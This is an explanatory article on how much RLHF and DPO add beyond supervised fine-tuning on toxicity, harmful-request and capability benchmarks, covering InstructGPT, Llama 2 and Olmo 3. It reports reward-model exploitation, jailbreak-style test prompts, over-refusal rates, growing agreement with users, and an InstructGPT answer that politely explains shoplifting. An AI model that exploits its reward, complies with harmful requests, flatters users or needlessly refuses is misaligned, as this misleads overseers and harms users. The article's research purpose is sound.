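# How reliably reinforcement learning from human feedback improves safety and capability benchmarks

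## What preference training adds after supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to give answers that score well. The method took its modern form in 2017, when researchers applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Work on text summaries followed, and in 2022 OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.

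RLHF comes late in a model's training, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. It absorbs a lot of knowledge this way, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), a pretrained model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore apply SFT, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model then responds like an assistant even before RLHF.

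Many claims about RLHF are based on comparing the finished model with the pretrained one, which credits RLHF with any gains from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contribution of preference training is the difference in benchmark results between the SFT model and the same model after training on preferences.

### InstructGPT, step by step

The InstructGPT recipe is no longer current, but most later ones are variations on it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and compared model outputs.

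For SFT, the contractors wrote answers to 12,725 training prompts. They had written most of the prompts too; the rest came from OpenAI's customers. SFT minimises a loss that *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) gives in its usual current form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \sum_{i} m_i \,\big[-\log \pi(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\big]$$

Here $\pi(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gives token $w_i$ of the example, given the tokens before it. The mask $m_i$ is 1 inside the example answer and 0 elsewhere, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict users' questions. An answer token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. The loss falls only when the model gives higher probability to the one answer somebody wrote, and the formula contains no information about bad answers.

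Comparisons supply what is missing. On 33,207 further prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They built it from an SFT model by replacing the last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

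$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards. Training the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ for the other, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

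Suppose that 73 of 100 people would prefer A to B. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of ln(73/27), or about 1. The reward model learns this gap from many individual choices on similar pairs. If it scores A and B equally, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the labeller chose. If it scores A one unit higher, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B, which averages to 0.58 over the 73/27 split. A gap of 2 raises the average to 0.67, because the added loss on the 27 choices for B outweighs the reduction on the other 73. The fitted gap reflects how lopsided the choices were. Adding 5 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to another answer's reward.

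In the last step the SFT model writes answers to 31,144 new prompts, all from customers and none with human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise the score. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

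Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities of the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This second term is the KL penalty. (The final InstructGPT models also trained on ordinary pretraining text during PPO, to limit losses on standard capability tests.)

The penalty exists because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and strong optimisation will exploit its errors. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained a language model against one of them and scored the results with both. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples.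 After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the later apparent improvement was specific to one set of labels.

How much $\beta$ matters is easier to see from the exact solution of the objective, which makes the probability of each answer proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the SFT model is equally likely to write either of the two answers and their rewards differ by 1, the ideal trained model writes A 2.7 times as often as B with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops well short of this exact solution, but the formula also shows a limit of the method. Because it multiplies the SFT model's own probabilities, an answer that the SFT model would almost never produce stays rare unless its reward is enormous. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind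 of training, says more bluntly that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes.

SFT and PPO took far less compute than pretraining. For the 175-billion-parameter model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the PPO stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Direct preference optimization

Running PPO means keeping several large models in play and generating fresh answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began from the exact solution above and turned it around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the trained model: $\beta$ times the log of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference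 between two rewards, and in a difference the prompt's term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but replaces the reward with how much more likely the answer has become since SFT. At the start nothing has changed, so the gap between the two answers is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the gap is 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. For a gap of 1, the ratio of the two probabilities would have to grow by the factor of 22,000 from before. In a preferred answer of 200 tokens, raising each token's probability by only about 5% is enough.

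DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, but they train on different data. DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, which may come from other models, while PPO uses scored responses that the current model generates during training. Results for one method are therefore decent but not conclusive evidence about the other.

DPO also allows a clean test of whether comparisons add anything that further imitation would not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run at the Allen Institute for AI on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 70.3 on ten capability benchmarks after SFT. The researchers paired answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, with answers from a very weak one, Qwen3 0.6B. More SFT on the strong answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs, with the same strong answers as the preferred ones, raised it to 72.9.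 Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the strong answers were no better than what the model had already seen in SFT, so it had nothing more to learn by imitating them but could still learn from their contrast with the weak answers. The experiment used no human preferences, so it is evidence for learning from contrasts but doesn't test whether people's choices are a good source of them.

### AI labels, automatic checks and the pipelines of 2026

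The same formulas apply wherever the preferences come from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists AI feedback among the standard formats of preference data and notes that a model judge is cheap to run at scale, but the trained model may inherit the judge's biases. Almost all of Olmo 3's DPO data comes from AI feedback. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data includes 125,000 pairs that favor a strong model's response over a weak model's, which need no judge, and another 125,000 for which GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected responses.

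Training called RLHF may no longer use new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon pipeline whose last stage, labelled "RLHF", trains against a publicly available reward model. The prompts come from the dataset that Anthropic's contractors helped to build in 2022, but the contractors' choices between responses are not used in the training. Human judgement enters only through whatever data shaped the reward model.

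Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) differs even more from RLHF, because a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution, and nobody's preference is involved. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the same objective as in RLHF, including the KL penalty, except that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A gain in mathematics after RLVR is therefore not evidence about RLHF, although both are "reinforcement learning after SFT" and summaries often conflate them. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 also uses a model judge to score ordinary chat.

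Some current pipelines have no preference stage at all. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why its developers chose RLVR over RLHF: every training prompt allowed an automatic check, so they could do without a reward model and its noise. The small model in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) goes through heavy SFT and then 200 steps of RLVR. *What Broke & Why* describes leaving out preference training as common for reasoning and agent work. Where the stage survives, its position varies:

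| Model | Stages after pretraining | Source of preferences | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT, reward model, PPO | About 40 contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Comparisons of its own answers with other models' | Lambert and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Strong-over-weak pairs and a model judge | Ettinger and colleagues |
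| Rufus-Air (2026) | SFT, six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instructions and tool use, then RLHF | An existing open reward model | Chang and colleagues |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | SFT, RLVR | None | *Mellum2 Technical Report* |
| Dory1.0-4B (2026) | SFT, RLVR | None | *Dory1.0-4B* |

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit, and they wanted the model to spend as little time as possible optimizing for it. These recipes are all published, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not release full details of their training. The RLHF Book describes it as many repeated rounds, in which there may no longer be a single identifiable "SFT model."

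### The baseline decides the size of the gain

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions, and 73.4% of the time (±2) against the SFT baseline, both also at the same size. Only the comparison with the SFT baseline is evidence of what the later stages added. That effect is large, since an even match would be 50%, but it is much smaller than the effect measured against plain GPT-3.

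The three numbers come from separate comparisons with overlapping margins of error, so they don't establish a ranking, even though the few-shot prompt looks harder to beat than SFT. When Ouyang and colleagues measured all the models against one common opponent, SFT did better than few-shot GPT-3, which did better than plain GPT-3. Most of their test prompts came from people already using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, although a second test on prompts meant for GPT-3 gave similar results.

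Anthropic's study from the same year has no SFT baseline. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues used only "context distillation", which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. They describe this as much more like simple prompting than like supervised learning. Their main comparisons are against a context-distilled model of 52 billion parameters, so the win rates include any gain that training on good example answers might have produced alone. If these win rates are comparable to either InstructGPT figure, it is the 71% rather than the 73.4%.

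SFT baselines vary in strength. InstructGPT's was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts, and the answers that contractors wrote to their own prompts averaged 38 tokens, or about two sentences. Tülu 3's SFT stage used about a million examples and Rufus-Air's nine million, many of them written by capable models. Preference training in 2026 starts from a much better model than the one InstructGPT beat, so there is no reason to expect InstructGPT's 2022 margin to carry over.

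When several training stages follow SFT, comparing only the SFT model with the final one can hide what each stage did. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the largest Tülu 3 model scored 63.4% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 67.3% after RLVR. The stages after SFT raised the score by 3.9 points overall, even though DPO lowered it by 3.5. The stages also interact. Ettinger and colleagues ran each combination once and found that DPO raised their benchmark average by 2.6 points when it was the last stage and by 2.2 when RLVR followed.

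The baseline can even determine whether RLHF appears to raise or lower a score. Chang and colleagues measure RLHF against the checkpoint it started from. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares answers, RLHF raised the win rate from 38.6% to 53.0%. That is still below the 60.3% scored by the developer's own finished version of the same pretrained model.

How large a change looks also depends on whether an author reports it in percentage points or in relative terms. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The rate was 39.0% for the pretrained model, 3.0% after SFT on ordinary (non-reasoning) assistant data, and 3.9% at the end, after DPO and reinforcement learning. Overall, the rate fell by 35.1 points, a relative decrease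 of 90%. After SFT, however, it rose by 0.9 points, a relative increase of 30%, and readers need the 3.0% starting rate to interpret either measure of that rise.

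## Toxicity of generated text

Researchers usually test toxicity by giving a language model the start of a sentence and scoring how rude or hateful its continuation is. The studies that allow a before-and-after comparison on this test find that RLHF has little effect beyond that of SFT. Some newer models write almost no toxic text on a different test, but the one model family with scores for each stage had already reached that level after SFT.

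### How the score works

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the standard benchmark, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored sentences for toxicity, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The prompts average about 12 tokens, and roughly 22,000 of the 100,000 are themselves toxic. The model under test continues each prompt for up to 20 tokens.

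The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores a short text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it may drive people out of a discussion.

A model can write a harmless continuation on one try and an offensive one on the next. Gehman and colleagues therefore drew 25 continuations per prompt, kept the highest score, and averaged these maxima over all prompts. The result is the expected maximum toxicity (EMT):

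$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1\le j\le k} T(y_{ij})$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $k$ the number of continuations per prompt, $y_{ij}$ the $j$-th continuation of prompt $i$, and $T$ its toxicity score. Suppose five continuations of one prompt score 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.62. Their mean is 0.20, but the prompt contributes the highest score, 0.62. If five continuations of another prompt all score 0.20, the mean is the same but the prompt contributes only 0.20. The EMT over the two prompts is 0.41. The measure depends on how much a model's outputs vary as well as on their average toxicity.

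Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) also depends on $k$, the number of continuations sampled per prompt. If each continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 23% with five samples and 72% with 25. EMT figures from studies that use different values of $k$ are therefore not comparable.

GPT-3 had an EMT of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic prompts. Half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Gehman and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing toxicity in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. Continuing its pretraining on non-toxic web documents lowered EMT on non-toxic prompts from 0.51 to 0.37. Imitating clean text can therefore reduce toxicity a lot without preference data.

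### What the score misses

Perspective is less accurate on generated text than on human-written text. Gehman and colleagues agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 human-written documents but only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. The correlation between their judgements and its scores was 0.83 for the human-written documents and 0.65 for the generated texts.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the classifier and collects its known faults. The classifier scores each text in isolation, with no information about who is speaking to whom. It tends to miss hate speech that takes background knowledge to recognize, and it gives inflated scores to African-American English, reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The classifier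 also reads only the first 501 characters, which is enough for a 20-token continuation but leaves out most of a chatbot answer that runs to several paragraphs.

Researchers also disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, far more than in ordinary writing. On their account, a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of toxicity in real use. This doesn't rule out comparing two stages of one model, but it makes the 0.5 cutoff rather arbitrary.

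The largest safety problem that toxicity scores miss is harmful content in polite language. Ouyang and colleagues reproduce an InstructGPT answer that politely explains how to shoplift, with advice on switching bar codes and bribing employees. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that a Llama model complied with more harmful requests as it was further fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data, while the mean toxicity of its responses changed much less.

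### InstructGPT was less toxic only when told to be

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on 5,000 RealToxicityPrompts examples, which they drew about evenly across levels of prompt toxicity. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. They generated text at temperature 0, where the model always picks its likeliest next token, and reported mean toxicity instead of EMT. For the 175-billion-parameter models, the mean Perspective scores were:

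| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

The best-known result is that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Its mean toxicity score was 16% lower. Without the instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT had a mean toxicity score 40% higher than GPT-3's.

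These results fit a model that has become better at following any instructions it is given. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so the reward model was likely to favor answers that followed instructions. In the final evaluations, they put avoiding harm first. InstructGPT's toxicity results are therefore a poor guide to how much RLHF can reduce toxicity when the labels penalize toxic text.

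InstructGPT's advantage over the SFT baseline is less clear. Its mean toxicity score was 0.003 lower than the baseline's with the respectful instruction, 0.023 higher with no instruction and 0.144 higher with the offensive one. Among the smaller models given the respectful instruction, InstructGPT was less toxic than the SFT baseline at 1.3 billion parameters (0.179 against 0.196) and slightly more toxic at 6 billion (0.204 against 0.196). With no instruction, it was more toxic at every size.

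Contractors also rated the largest models' continuations of 1,729 prompts. Their ratings, like the classifier's scores, showed InstructGPT to be less toxic than GPT-3 only when the models were instructed to be respectful. They rated the SFT baseline least toxic, but they also found that its continuations followed least well from the prompts, and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the baseline often wrote very short or degenerate text.

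A model can lower its toxicity score by writing almost nothing. If one in ten of InstructGPT's uninstructed continuations had been blank and scored 0, its mean would have fallen from 0.234 to 0.211, the same as the SFT baseline's. Nobody has shown that blank or very short continuations explain the difference between the two models, but the gap is too small to rule this out. The scores therefore don't establish that RLHF made the model either more or less toxic. A fair comparison would need continuations of similar length and relevance.

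The SFT baseline trained for 16 passes over the example answers, but the PPO runs started from a separate SFT model that had trained for two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Some of the gap between the SFT and InstructGPT columns may come from this difference in training.

### Training on general preference data

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran a cleaner comparison in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They trained pretrained Llama-7B and three pretrained Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting model. For PPO, they used an existing reward model that picked the preferred answer in 69% of held-out pairs.

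Toxicity was measured as expected maximum toxicity (EMT), which is the highest toxicity score among five continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. The prompts included about 1,200 that easily provoke toxic text and another 1,200 non-toxic ones. Each set was tested separately with a system prompt that asked for moral behavior and with one that encouraged rudeness. In all four settings, toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and fell again after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible and often within the error bars.

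The same models changed much more on some of the other four measures:

| Measure | Test | Change from the pretrained model | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | EMT on RealToxicityPrompts | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, slight fall in PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 prejudiced statements | Up 150% | Mostly SFT |
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 immoral actions not recognized as wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then further gains in PPO and DPO |
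| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal details in 1,800 prompts that call them private | Up 12% | Mostly PPO and DPO |

The changes are averages over the four models, and the percentages for bias, truthfulness and privacy are relative changes. When the SFT model is used as the baseline instead, preference training slightly lowered toxicity, improved the ethics score and increased privacy leaks. Preference training was not the main cause of the large increase in bias or the loss of truthfulness, although summaries that treat SFT as part of RLHF attribute both to RLHF.

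The improvement in ethics may be smaller than it seems. Every action in that test is immoral, and the model has to say whether it is wrong, so "yes" is always the right answer. In the bias test, "yes" always counts as prejudice. A model that simply said yes more often would therefore score better on ethics and worse on bias, which is how the average scores changed. Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness made the models more likely to agree with users. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

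Li and colleagues attribute the toxicity results to the training data. They used Perspective to score both answers in each pair. Of the preferred answers, 5.7% scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, and the mean scores were 0.13 and 0.18. SFT raises toxicity because it trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO learn from the contrast between the two answers. Since the rejected answers are more toxic on average, this lowers toxicity, roughly cancelling the effect of SFT.

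This explanation fits the rise and fall, and the figures also suggest why the fall was so small. At most 14.3% of the pairs can contain a highly toxic answer (5.7% plus 8.6%), so in at least 85.7% of them annotators were choosing between answers for other reasons. The explanation also assumes that the rejected answer was the more toxic one in most pairs, which the averages do not establish. Li and colleagues also estimated how much individual training examples contributed to each change, as a way to find examples worth removing. Retraining without the toxic preferred answers would directly test their explanation.

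Two details of the setup make the small fall in toxicity after PPO and DPO harder to interpret. Both methods made the models' outputs more predictable, which can lower the highest of five scores even when the average stays the same. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because SFT also made outputs more predictable and toxicity rose. The two largest models were also trained at very low learning rates (in SFT, one fiftieth of the smallest model's rate), so they may have had less opportunity to change, although they did change on other measures.

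### Near-zero toxicity in Llama 2 and Olmo 3

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, looks like a counterexample. On ToxiGen, which tests for toxic text about demographic groups, 24.60% of the 70-billion-parameter pretrained model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the finished chat model. For the three smaller sizes, the rate fell from between 21% and 26% to 0.02% or less. Size cannot explain the contrast with Li and colleagues' models, since the rate for the 7-billion-parameter chat model was 0.00%.

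The two studies used very different training data. For Llama 2's SFT stage, Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and then wrote safe answers to them. In the preference stage, they picked the safest of several answers to such prompts, and Meta trained a separate reward model for safety. Meta used about 100,000 safety examples and about 900,000 helpfulness examples. Li and colleagues used SFT answers that had only been preferred to one alternative, and a language model had written both. A preferred answer can still be toxic if the alternative was also bad, and SFT trains the model to imitate it.

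The tests differ as well. A ToxiGen prompt lists toxic sentences about a group, and an unsafe model adds more. A chat model can score perfectly by refusing. Li and colleagues instead had their models continue an unfinished sentence, and EMT counts only the most toxic of five attempts. Meta measured the share of outputs that were toxic, sampling at temperature 0.1, which keeps a model close to its most likely wording. An occasional toxic output raises EMT much more than it raises Meta's measure.

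Llama 2 did become less toxic on its own test, but the comparison is between the pretrained model and the finished one, so it includes the effect of SFT. Training a model to be an assistant does not automatically bring the rate to zero. The 7-billion-parameter "instruct" versions of Falcon and MPT, two other open models of the time, still produced toxic text 7.89% and 16.33% of the time. Safety-specific data probably explains Llama 2's lower rate, but the results do not separate the effect of the safe example answers from that of the preference training that followed.

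Olmo 3 has scores for the separate stages. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,400 ToxiGen prompts and reported the percentage of safe responses, averaged over three runs:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The supervised data for the Think models included almost 80,000 prompts from two safety datasets, WildGuard and WildJailbreak. SFT on this data was evidently enough to produce a perfect score, so DPO could not improve on it. ToxiGen can still distinguish weaker models, since a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia scored 86.4 in the same comparison. Several of Olmo 3's scores on harmful requests did change after SFT, so a flat ToxiGen score does not mean that the later stages left safety unchanged.

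A perfect safety score in English may not carry over to other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave unsafe answers to none of 200 harmful requests in English, but to 13.7% of them after translation. Their test measures compliance with harmful requests rather than toxic wording.

### The classifier changes too

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective over the years without letting users select an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. The number of prompts classified as toxic had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. The mean score fell from 0.29 to 0.19 for the prompts and from 0.38 to 0.28 for their original continuations.

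A drift of 0.10 in the classifier's scores is more than four times the gap between InstructGPT and its SFT baseline when neither model was given an instruction. Anyone who scored an SFT model in 2020 and its RLHF successor in 2023 could have reported a large reduction in toxicity that came entirely from changes in the classifier. Scoring both models at the same time avoids the problem, but published comparisons often reuse old scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of one toxicity-reduction method months after publication, and its expected maximum toxicity (EMT) fell from the published 33.2% to 23.6%.

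Rankings also shifted, because models in the same table had often been scored at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the toxicity of model outputs from HELM, a public comparison of language models, when it was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the InstructGPT or Pythia measurements with the original tool. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its notion of toxicity, and that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service, another alternative, without changing the name. They recommend human labels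 where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions.

Using several classifiers also helps, particularly when one of them supplied the training reward. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) scored outputs from its toxicity experiments with the reward classifier and three others, and its main comparison between training methods held under all four. For older results, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check a new classifier against Perspective, but the release does not include scores for text that new models write.

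## Harmful requests and truthfulness

Toxicity tests can miss harmful advice that is politely worded, such as InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, so researchers also send requests that models should refuse and check whether the answers give real help. The most detailed results by training stage come from Olmo 3, where SFT produced most of the improvement and DPO, using preferences from AI models, then undid part of it on several tests. In Anthropic's experiments with human labels, the effect on safety depended on whether the labels penalized harm.

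### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

Two error rates describe how a model handles such requests:

$$U = \frac{\text{harmful requests the model helps with}}{\text{harmful requests}}, \qquad O = \frac{\text{harmless requests the model refuses}}{\text{harmless requests}}$$

$U$ is the unsafe-response rate and $O$ is the over-refusal rate. A model can get $U$ to 0 by refusing every request, which makes it useless, or $O$ to 0 by answering every request, including harmful ones. A fall in one rate is therefore clearly an improvement only if the other has not risen.

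Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that use similar words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) and 250 harmless prompts in the same style.

A single safety average can hide over-refusal. Ettinger and colleagues average six tests for Olmo 3. They took the set from *Tulu 3* (2024), which gives each test equal weight. Harmless requests make up half of the WildJailbreak score and a little over half of XSTest, and the other four tests don't penalize refusals. A model that refused every request would therefore score about 82 out of 100, well above the 70.7 of the finished Olmo 3 Think 7B.

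On WildJailbreak, K2-V2 70B Instruct refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Its safety average of 88.5 was still the highest among the models that Ettinger and colleagues compared with Olmo 3 Think 32B.

### Unsafe answers at each stage of Olmo 3

Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab tested twelve released versions of Olmo 3 7B in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They used 436 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm, and 1,200 from AILuminate, an industry benchmark. Each model answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave substantive help. The researchers also ran SORRY-Bench's own judge, a smaller model trained to detect whether an answer fulfils the request. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge counted against the model:

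| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench, Claude judge | AILuminate, Claude judge | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |

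The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. In both branches, the rate fell substantially with SFT and rose again with DPO. Reinforcement learning then lowered the Think model's rate to roughly its level after SFT. The Instruct model ended with a higher rate than after SFT on all three measures.

The first of those three rises, from 3.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, is too small to mean much, since it is an increase from 13 to 17 unsafe answers out of 436. The Cognizant researchers also ran the Instruct SFT model a second time at the same setting and got 3.9%, the same rate as the final model.

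The other two increases are better supported. The SFT model's second run gave 5.4% on AILuminate and 14.7% with SORRY-Bench's own judge, both still far below the final model's rates. On AILuminate, the final model gave about 60 more unsafe answers than the SFT model did in its first run. The 95% interval for that increase is roughly 3 to 7 points, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples.

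The researchers calculated paired intervals, which compare two models' answers to the same prompts, only for the two finished models. Think had a higher unsafe rate than Instruct by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and by 5.6 on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). These intervals don't show the effect of DPO or any other single stage. They also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two branches used different training data.

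Two details affect how much credit SFT should get. The pretrained model received each request as raw text to continue, while the later models received it in a chat format, so some of the initial fall may come from the change of format. The Instruct branch also had two rounds of SFT, because Ettinger and colleagues started it from the Think SFT model. The second round, whose data included about 110,000 prompts from safety datasets, further lowered the unsafe rate from 8.9% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 4.8% on AILuminate.

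### DPO also reduced over-refusal

The Cognizant study has no test of over-refusal, so it cannot distinguish a model that has become careless from one that has become less prone to refuse in general. Ettinger and colleagues ran tests of both kinds on the same 7B models. Higher is better in every row, and each score is a percentage averaged over three runs:

| Test | Instruct: SFT | DPO | Final | Think: SFT | DPO | Final |
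|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe answers | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| DoAnythingNow, refusals | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 23.4 |
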